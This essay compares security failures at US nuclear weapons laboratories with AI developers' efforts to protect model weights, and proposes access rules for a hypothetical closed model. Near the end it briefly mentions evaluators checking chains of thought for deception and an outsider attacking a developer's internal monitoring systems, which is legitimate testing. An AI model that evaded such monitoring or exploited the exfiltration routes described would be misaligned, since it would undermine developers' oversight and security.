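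### Ninety days in 1999

In March 1999, amid reports that China had obtained American warhead designs, President Clinton asked his outside intelligence advisers, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), to examine security at the laboratories. The board assigned four members, including a physicist, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency and former senator Warren Rudman, who led the panel. In 90 days they and their staff interviewed more than a hundred witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five sites. Clinton had asked about management and structure, so the panel did not decide whether anyone had spied.

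The panel wrote that the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, had embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst". It found a deep-rooted culture of disregard for security and sometimes hostility to it. Officials often mentioned arrogance, and the panel was not surprised that nuclear physicists would resent rules from administrators who did not fully understand their work. When the department told one laboratory to monitor outgoing email for secrets, staff checked the messages but not the attached files. At a weapons laboratory, someone found an unlocked safe of restricted data that guards had not checked for months. A mid-level official reportedly implied that this was not a real lapse, because the lock needed jiggling before the door would open.

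Much of the resistance came from officials rather than scientists. In February 1998 Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to reform its counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies. The laboratories did not receive a plan until March 1999. Some officials refused to help, saying only that the reforms wouldn't work.

*Management and Planning*, the part of the panel's report that covers recurring weaknesses, describes how foreign visits outgrew the checks on them. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, the yearly number of visitors to the main weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900. Visitors from countries the department considered an intelligence threat rose from 500 to more than 1,600, and to about 2,600 by 1998. In 1994 the department let Los Alamos and Sandia skip some background checks to save money and clear a backlog. Government investigators later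 found that suspected foreign agents had visited without officials knowing their backgrounds. The panel still wanted the visits to continue, because some foreign scientists were almost irreplaceable. For example, a team of three Chinese citizens and a Hungarian at Oak Ridge had recently won a leading supercomputing prize.

The department had spent heavily on keeping intruders out. Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed guard. In 1999 the department nominally allotted over $800 million a year to securing its weapons work, but its counterintelligence programme had spent $2.3 million in 1997, about two-thirds of that programme's budget. Clearances, which let people see secrets after a background check, often went to people who did not need them. One laboratory gave high-level clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need to see anything classified, and some people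 got clearances to shorten their walk from the car to the office.

The panel also blamed management. Sandia had answered to nine security offices within the Department of Energy. Senior officials could not clearly say who they reported to. There had been nine energy secretaries in 22 years, so staff who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave.

The panel concluded that the department could not reform itself. It recommended moving the weapons work to a new agency, either largely self-governing within the department or wholly independent. It insisted that the scientists keep their outside contacts, and argued that the country did not have to choose between science and security. It cited NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as agencies that had advanced science while keeping a respectable security record. The comparison is weak because neither designs nuclear weapons.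 The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, was a closer model. Its security officials voted on management decisions, and each satellite's budget included the cost of protecting it. But the office mostly manages contracts with companies and has no large community of research scientists to persuade.

Later in 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department.

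### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

The scandal behind the Rudman inquiry began in 1995, when a US intelligence agency obtained a classified Chinese document describing seven American warheads. Investigators pursued only one, the W-88, and looked only at bomb designers in the national laboratories. The Rudman panel objected that many government and military organisations had held key information about the W-88 since at least 1983, so the leak might have come from any of them. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the evidence in most cases supported "plausible inferences" about espionage at the laboratories but did not prove who had lost what.

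Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American engineer at Los Alamos. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts over classified data he had copied onto ten tapes. News On 6's *Agreement would free ex-Los Alamos worker* put the total at 806 megabytes. The material included nuclear design and source codes, according to *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*. Prosecutors did not charge Lee with giving secrets to China, but they alleged in some counts that he had meant to help a foreign country.

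Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped the other 58. The offence was unlawful retention of national defence information, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Lee admits that he used an unsecured computer to copy a file onto a tape and deliberately kept the tape, knowing he was not allowed to have it outside the secure area. Under the plea agreement he also swore that he had never let any unauthorised person have the tapes or files, and had never intended to. ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reports that the judge apologised to him for the unfair way the government had held him.

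The plea established that Lee had broken the rules on purpose, but not that he had committed espionage or that the tapes were safe. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone else read them. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Attorney General Janet Reno* (2000) said that the fate of seven tapes was unknown, that a plea offered the best chance of finding out, and that a trial might have forced the government to reveal nuclear secrets. Two days before the plea, Lee's lawyers disclosed that he had also made copies of tapes, according to Berkeley Daily Planet's *Unsealed documents shed light on Wen Ho Lee plea deal talks* (2001). The government had held him for nine months without knowing how many copies to look for.

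Lee's job gave him legitimate access to secret files, but he still had to get them out of the secure system. In 1986, inspectors at one weapons laboratory warned that any authorised user could move classified files to the open part of the computer system without detection. In June 1999, months after the scandal broke, the Rudman panel found that an employee could still copy secret weapons data to a tape and walk out with it. A working barrier between the secure and open systems would have made Lee's copying much harder, whatever his colleagues thought of security. The department's failure to fix the weakness for thirteen years is better evidence that attitudes mattered than Lee's copying is, though confused management could have caused the same delay.

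### The Hamre commission blames the cure as well

The department tightened security after the Lee affair. In May 2000 it discovered that two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data were missing at Los Alamos. They turned up more than a month later in an area investigators had already searched twice. That October, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set up a 19-member commission under John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense. The commission examined all the department's laboratories, including those that did no secret work.

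The Commission on Science and Security reported in 2002 that the Department of Energy's own policies and practices risked undermining both its security and its science. Hamre explained how in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Officials had imposed new security rules on every laboratory, whether or not it had secrets to protect. Morale fell, and scientists and security staff lost trust in one another. The scientists thought security staff cared more about proving that people had followed the rules than about protecting secrets, and security staff thought scientists could not be trusted without detailed rules.

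The commission found no scientist who thought protecting national security information was unimportant, and no security official who thought scientists could do without outside contacts. This suggests that people mostly disagreed about which information needed protection and how much. It does not refute the Rudman panel, because few scientists would have told a government commission that security was unimportant so soon after a spy scandal.

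Hamre said that excellent science and sound security "are not mutually exclusive objectives", as Scorcia (2002) reported. The commission had partly started from that view, because Spencer Abraham, who had succeeded Richardson, had asked it to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science. Its proposals are therefore more useful than its assurance that the two are compatible. It wanted each laboratory's director to be responsible for both science and security, and the department to buy better systems for checking identities and spotting suspicious patterns in data. It also wanted the strictest protection for the few activities that needed it. Hamre compared these activities to islands in an ocean of unclassified work.

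The commission disliked the label "sensitive unclassified", which gave scientists no clear idea of what they could share. Witkowsky explains in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that the commission wanted officials either to classify such information or to protect it under rules with a legal basis and clear definitions. An AI company that marks many of its documents "confidential" without defining the term has the same problem.

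### Scientists' attitudes or bad management?

Both inquiries found the department's management dysfunctional, but they disagreed about whether a lack of money was also to blame. The Rudman panel thought the department's $18 billion budget ruled that out as the reason employees could still copy secrets to tape. The Hamre commission called spending on new security technology "woefully inadequate". Both could be right if the department had enough money but spent it on the wrong things. The commission noted that security funding had recently grown a lot, but almost none of it had gone towards replacing a slow, paper-based system.

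The Rudman panel blamed much of the scientists' hostility to security on arrogance and complacency, while the Hamre commission emphasised distrust, which clumsy rules had made worse. The accounts differ partly because the panel reported before most of the crackdown and the commission reported afterwards. The new rules of 1999 and 2000 cannot have caused the neglect of the 1980s, but they show that officials can respond to a careless culture in a way that makes people less willing to cooperate.

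The Rudman panel listed an effective polygraph programme for high-risk work among the reforms the Department of Energy had not finished. But three years later, the Hamre commission wanted polygraphs used mainly in investigations and only sparingly to screen employees. Hamre also found that reorganisation had left the department and its new nuclear agency with separate counterintelligence programmes under separate chiefs, which made it harder to piece together signs of spying.

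### Did the reforms work?

The Department of Energy said it had begun to carry out 39 of the Hamre commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics. In January 2004, the department's Office of Inspector General published *Safeguards Over Sensitive Technology*, a report on how Sandia, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge controlled sensitive technology in joint research and in work for outside clients. Auditors examined 198 agreements at the three laboratories.

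None of the files showed that staff had compared partners' names with the government's lists of prohibited parties. Sandia had a computer system that could do this automatically but did not use it. Six of the agreements at Sandia involved classified work. For two of them, the laboratory never submitted the form setting the security level. The department approved the forms for the other four an average of 583 days after the agreements began. The department's performance targets encouraged laboratories to form partnerships but did not cover protecting technology, so managers had little reason to follow up on the paperwork.

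The auditors also identified seven projects at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge that had foreign staff and possibly sensitive technology but no evidence of proper authorisation. The NNSA replied that the laboratories had vetted everyone under existing regulations and that the technologies were not sensitive under the applicable rules. *Labs*, a Military.com article, quotes the inspector general as saying auditors found no direct evidence of a security compromise. The audit is therefore good evidence that the laboratories' procedures were poor, but not that secrets were stolen.

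That August the inspector general found that Los Alamos had an inaccurate list of its classified desktop computers, according to FCW's *Los Alamos vulnerable to PC theft, inspector general declares* (2004). Route Fifty's *Auditors rip Los Alamos over lax PC controls* (2004) describes similar criticism of the laboratory's control over laptops. Los Alamos had recently suspended classified work after another security scare. A laboratory that does not know how many classified computers it has may not notice when one disappears. The same is true of copies of a model's weights, so Meta's inventory of them is worth the effort.

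Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led an 18-month review of the whole weapons complex. In *NNSA Security*, Mies (2005) acknowledged that the new agency had met many of its own goals for building security into its work, but found that old attitudes persisted, as reflected in the common saying "Negotiations begin when the order is issued." Protection against insiders was still weak. Employees trusted the security organisation so little that they were more likely than staff elsewhere to take complaints to the press first or seek whistle-blower protection. Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions, and Mies attributed the repetition partly to the lack of a reliable system for following up their findings.

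Mies also found that production staff saw security as part of their mission, while researchers tended to see it as an extra or as a service others provided. This is the most direct evidence in any of the reviews that a research culture matters, because both groups worked in the same weapons complex, under the same agency and secrecy laws. The comparison is imperfect because production staff handle weapon parts and nuclear materials, which are easier to recognise as dangerous than a computer file. Mies also drew on the Rudman report for his account of the culture, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

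According to Lab Manager, a later expert committee found that the laboratories had strengthened their safety and security systems so much that the systems no longer needed special attention. Relations between the laboratories' managers and the NNSA were still poor. Hamre had argued that no one could secure secrets without trust between scientists and security staff. The committee was describing a different relationship, but its findings suggest that security can improve substantially while people still resent the organisation enforcing it. None of these reviews measured whether fewer secrets were getting out.

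### How far the comparison reaches

AI companies differ from the weapons laboratories in several ways that affect how easily someone could steal from them.

| | Weapons laboratories | Most AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | A government background investigation before anyone sees secret designs | Ordinary employment checks |
| Law | Wilfully keeping secret defence information is a crime, with up to ten years in prison in Lee's case | Stealing trade secrets is a crime, but the information is not classified |
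| Computers | Separate networks for classified work | Mostly company and cloud networks, some with restricted areas |
| Location of the secret | Documents, computer codes, factories and people's heads | For weights, a set of files; for training methods, as scattered as warhead designs |
| What a thief still needs | Nuclear material and a way to build the weapon | Suitable chips |

Lee already had a clearance, so he did not have to defeat any of the controls that only a government can provide. He exploited the lack of an effective barrier between secure and open computers, and an AI company can build such a barrier without asking the government to vet anyone. It is still reasonable to fear that AI companies will do worse than the laboratories against foreign spies. The laboratories lost control of secret files despite having clearances, armed guards and severe laws, and a company has fewer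 means of detecting spies.

The legal difference is larger, and it makes the threat of prison a weaker deterrent at an AI company. Lee committed a felony just by keeping a tape he was not supposed to have, but merely possessing a trade secret does not break California's trade-secret law. Even Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, got less than a year in prison.

Weights are easier to guard than warhead designs because the developer can know where they are. Information about the W-88 had spread to so many organisations that investigators could not be sure which one had leaked it. A developer that keeps only a few copies of its weights can watch each of them. Weight files are also much larger. The data Lee copied would cross a gigabit connection in about six seconds, and Muse Spark Open takes up about a thousand times as much space.

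The theft of a file is easier to hide than the theft of nuclear material. In 1994 the Department of Energy reported that its plutonium records and measurements had differed by a total of 6,174 pounds over 50 years. Officials at nuclear facilities have long blamed such gaps mostly on imprecise measurement and on residue left in machinery and waste. Even so, a large enough theft will eventually show up in the accounts because less plutonium is left. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so counting files will never reveal the theft, and the developer has to rely on access and network records to detect it.

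Warhead designs can stay on an isolated network because few people need them. If an AI company withholds a model's weights but lets the public use it through a service, the machines holding the weights must have some connection to the outside world. A model that only a few researchers use can be isolated as strictly as warhead designs.

The weapons laboratories never published warhead designs by default. Los Alamos began as a closed town during the Second World War and opened up later, and scientists who join the weapons programme know that much of their work will stay secret. Their record is good evidence of how people trained in open science behave after accepting secrecy, but weaker evidence of how researchers behave when they joined an AI company expecting to publish and learned afterwards that their best model would be an exception.

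## Can a laboratory close one model without closing everything?

Weapons scientists know before they start that much of their work will stay secret. An open-leaning laboratory can give its researchers the same warning about a single model. Suppose a laboratory of 500 people publishes most of its papers and weights, and is about to train a large language model called Heron. It hopes to release Heron too, but some staff think the model may be dangerously good at hacking. The table lists six changes the laboratory could make for Heron alone, and the claim about open cultures that each change addresses.

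| Change | Claim it answers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before training that Heron may stay closed | Staff expect to publish | Surprising abilities in a model meant for release |
| Name the people who can read the weights | Many staff have access | Theft by someone on the list |
| Keep Heron's files apart | Many staff have access | Flaws in the separate system |
| Review related papers and code | Staff expect to publish | Conversation |
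| Limit collaborators to hosted access | Academics collaborate | Imitation from Heron's answers |
| End access when people leave | People change jobs often | Whatever they remember |

### Before and during training

The decision has to come early because copies pile up. If the laboratory saves a checkpoint every day for two months, about sixty versions of Heron will exist before anyone tests the finished one. If all 500 staff can read the storage, closing Heron afterwards means finding all sixty, plus any copies staff made for experiments. If the folder is closed from the start, the laboratory can open it later in a minute.

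The laboratory should write down who will decide about release, which test results would keep Heron closed, and when staff will hear the decision. If no date is set, "may stay closed" can become "never published" without anyone deciding it. Researchers who dislike the terms can join another project. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff similarly record how they plan to deploy each leading model, from internal use to open release, and consider the plan when choosing tests.

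Next, the laboratory might set permissions so that all 500 people can question Heron, sixty can train it further through an approved program, and eight can read the files. At a yearly risk of 0.1% per reader, cutting the readers from 500 to eight lowers the yearly chance of a loss from about 39% to under 1%. Each permission should expire after a few months unless someone renews it, so that people who have moved to another project lose access automatically.

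Separate storage matters more at an open-leaning laboratory because it has software that uploads model weights to a public site. That software may be able to read the storage that holds finished models, in which case one wrong folder name could publish Heron. Anthropic released Claude Code's source through a roughly similar packaging mistake. Heron therefore needs its own storage, accounts and administrators, and the upload software should have no permission to read anything stored there.

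Code is harder to separate because Heron probably shares most of its training code with the laboratory's open models. If the laboratory copied all of it into a private repository, engineers would have to make every fix twice, and the two versions would gradually diverge. It makes more sense to leave the shared code where it is and keep only Heron's own parts private: its settings, its mixture of training data and any special exercises. The laboratory can then withhold all of Heron's weights but only some of the knowledge behind them, because its open models use most of the same methods.

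That also limits what a publication review can do. Authors who used Heron or its private code would send their papers to two reviewers, at least one of them a researcher. The reviewers would ask whether the paper would help an outsider reproduce the ability that made Heron worth closing. They would have two weeks to answer and would give written reasons for a refusal. If they missed the deadline, the paper would go to a senior manager. All other papers would go out as before.

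### Collaborators and leavers

University partners would use Heron on the laboratory's servers and keep their copies of its open models. Doctoral students need extra care because, without an advance agreement on what a thesis may contain, the laboratory may later have to either reveal a secret or keep a student from getting a degree.

When people leave, the laboratory should close their accounts that day and change any shared passwords they knew. It should also check their file transfers going back well before their last month, as Linwei Ding's case showed. People who move from Heron to an open project inside the same laboratory need the same treatment, though they can still be reached if somebody has a question. Leavers should also get a list of what is still secret, so that they don't have to guess at their next job interview.

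### DeepMind's review went beyond security

Google DeepMind tightened its rules for a whole area of research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo. According to Márquez in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, one researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper for general use now.

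At the pace of progress measured up to 2023, the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months, so a rival using methods six months out of date needs about 2^(6/8), or 1.7, times as much. A six-month embargo on every new method would therefore handicap rivals by roughly that factor at most, and by less if they found the methods themselves or hired someone who knew them.

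ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind's review also stopped papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with competing models. In some cases it blocked papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Such papers would do little to help anyone copy Gemini. A researcher whose paper is blocked for public relations reasons will reasonably doubt the next refusal, even if there is a good security reason for it. Heron's reviewers should therefore answer one narrow question and explain their decisions in writing.

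DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that the policy had changed. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and ITdaily says the rules were the direct reason some people left.

The rules do not seem to explain most of the later departures. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three current DeepMind employees and one former employee blamed rivals' offers and low morale. In one week in June 2026, Gemini co-leader Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who helped invent AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned the same month over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

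There is also little sign that the rules slowed DeepMind's work on its own models. In late 2025, months after the reports of tighter review, Gemini 3 outperformed every rival. By August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on the company's neglect of coding ability. A developer can evidently publish less and still build a leading model, at least for a while.

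Outsiders probably lose more. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that researchers in many industries would have less access to DeepMind's work, and doubted that the lab would now release something as important as AlphaFold so readily. The reported embargo covered strategic work on generative AI, so it might not have applied to the original AlphaFold, but her broader point holds because outsiders cannot build on papers they can't read.

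### Meta's inner office

Meta came closer to closing off one project. In 2025 it gathered the researchers building its next leading models into a small group called TBD Lab, next to Mark Zuckerberg's desk. Huang reports in *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that staff had to pass two layers of security and carry badges with special privileges to enter the new AI organisation's area. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg's AI Lab Has 'Few Seats on the Boat'* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the work needed 50 to 100 people rather than many hundreds. His reason was productivity, because one person who isn't contributing does more harm in a small team, but a group that size is also much easier to protect.

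Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a journalist's walk through the area in September 2025. The journalist saw a couple of dozen researchers at work and some whiteboards that might have shown plans for the next model, but could not decipher them. Restricting entry by badge gives little protection if staff bring guests past the whiteboards.

Meta also tightened publication at FAIR, its long-established research laboratory. The Information reported that FAIR's researchers would have to put their papers through an additional review. Six people familiar with the matter said some members saw this as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta was also pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts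 may be accurate, because a review can be slow and irritating without preventing publication.

The changes bothered Yann LeCun, FAIR's co-founder and chief scientist, so much that he wondered aloud to colleagues in September whether he should resign from that post. In November he told staff that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). His departure can't be attributed to secrecy alone, because he had other grievances. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* reports that he was reacting partly to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its superintelligence labs. He also rejected the company's emphasis on large language models. Between his September remark and his announcement, Meta said it would cut about 600 AI jobs, including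 some at FAIR, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*.

### OpenAI's tents

The restrictions most like Heron's were at OpenAI. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only staff with access to the project could discuss it. They called the practice "tenting", and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it restricted the sharing of code and data between teams, as well as conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*, a summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, describes wider measures at OpenAI, which kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, installed biometric locks and tightened entry to its data centres.

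OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up that work after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. If DeepSeek did so, tents and fingerprint scanners would not have prevented it. OpenAI said the measures were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any particular incident.

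The work was far from finished a year later. AsiaOne reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's product development, has recently taken charge of securing its internal systems. He reportedly ordered the move of a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026. If all of them had been doing other work, the remaining engineers would each have had to produce a third more to keep output the same. There seems to be no public measurement of how much the move slowed OpenAI down. The work took this much effort partly because OpenAI started late and was reorganising systems that thousands of people already relied on. The laboratory has much less to reorganise if it plans for Heron before training it.

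### What Meta promises for a dangerous model

The second version of Meta's framework, dated 7 April 2026, seems to be the latest. In it, Meta promises "heightened access controls" on the weights of any model that reaches its high or critical risk level, but that wording doesn't limit how many people may keep their access. At the critical level, Meta also promises to prevent theft and tampering only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The high level has no such qualification, so the written promise is weaker for the more dangerous model.

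According to the framework, the strictest limits on access are "functionally incompatible with continued active development" because more of the team needs to interact with the model. Meta therefore says it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, whereas the 2025 version of the framework simply required staff to stop.

If Meta is right about this, a list of eight readers would stop work on Heron. Meta is probably right about only some of the work, since a researcher can question or retrain Heron without holding the files. But an engineer debugging a training run may need to examine the weights at three in the morning. If the run uses 5,000 chips at $2 an hour each, waiting a day for permission wastes $240,000. The laboratory can avoid most of that loss by keeping one of the eight on call, which is far less risky than giving everyone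 access in case they need it.

### What secrecy costs the staff

Strict security also slows research in less visible ways. People wait for approvals, cannot export all the data from an experiment, and have fewer colleagues to discuss puzzling results with. Safety research may be affected most, because studying how a powerful model misbehaves usually requires the most powerful model available. The limits on Heron would therefore seriously hinder the people trying to find out whether it is dangerous.

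Narrow restrictions take less work to enforce. Suppose the laboratory runs 2,000 experiments a week, 100 of them involving Heron, and a security reviewer needs half an hour to read the code for each. Reviewing only the Heron experiments would take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. Reviewing every experiment would take 1,000 hours, or 25 full-time reviewers in a laboratory of 500 people. For much the same reason, the Hamre commission wanted the nuclear laboratories to limit their strictest protection to the few activities that needed it.

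Resentment can itself be a security problem. CERT, the Carnegie Mellon research programme that studied insider theft, has looked at this since at least 2016, when Moore, Perl and colleagues published *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*. Employers usually try to force staff to act in the organisation's interests. Moore's *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* argues that relying too heavily on force can make insider threats worse, and that employers should also give staff reasons to act in those interests willingly. CERT's researchers study how engaged people are in their jobs, how connected they feel to those around them, and whether they think the organisation supports them.

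The CERT presentation *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) gives figures on the last of these. CERT surveyed members of an information-sharing group for organisations that were setting up insider-threat programmes. It plotted how often employees misused computers against how much support the organisation seemed to give them. The line had a slope of −1, so one more point of support went with one less point of misuse on CERT's scales.

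This evidence is encouraging but thin. Only 23 of about 90 organisations responded, and those may have been unusual. With 23 cases, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.41 to pass the usual 5% test, and a slope alone does not show how strong the correlation is. Causation could also run the other way, because an employer that has caught several thieves may become harsher towards everyone else. A comparison between organisations also cannot show that the employees who felt unsupported were the ones who misbehaved.

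The proposed mechanism is still plausible. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes disgruntlement as a common motive for sabotage, theft and espionage, and suggests reducing it through fair pay, flexible work and constructive supervision. The laboratory could also support the people who build Heron by deciding promptly on their papers and telling them clearly which of their activities the security team monitors.

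The laboratory should do these things in addition to limiting access. They might stop a bitter researcher from copying files, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service that had hacked a researcher with no grievance. Limiting who can read the weights works against both.

### Letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators need to see material that the laboratory may hide from most of its own staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The access included raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Evaluators can check this text for signs of deception, but it is some of the most sensitive material a developer can share other than the weights, because a rival could use it to train an imitation.

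Outside assessors gained wider access in autumn 2026, as some developers were restricting their own employees' access. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. These arrangements need not give anyone else access to the weights, but they do increase the number of people who know how the company works and who will later talk to other laboratories as part of their jobs.

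The evaluators can also find security flaws that the company has missed. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic fixed them, giving that one outsider access may have made its models more secure overall.

For Heron, the laboratory could list evaluators by name on the same lists as its own staff, with separate permissions and expiry dates. It should also have the written rule that OpenAI's dismissed staff asked for, setting out which employees may tell evaluators what. Without it, an employee who is unsure may say too much, or say nothing and leave the evaluator to miss a real danger.
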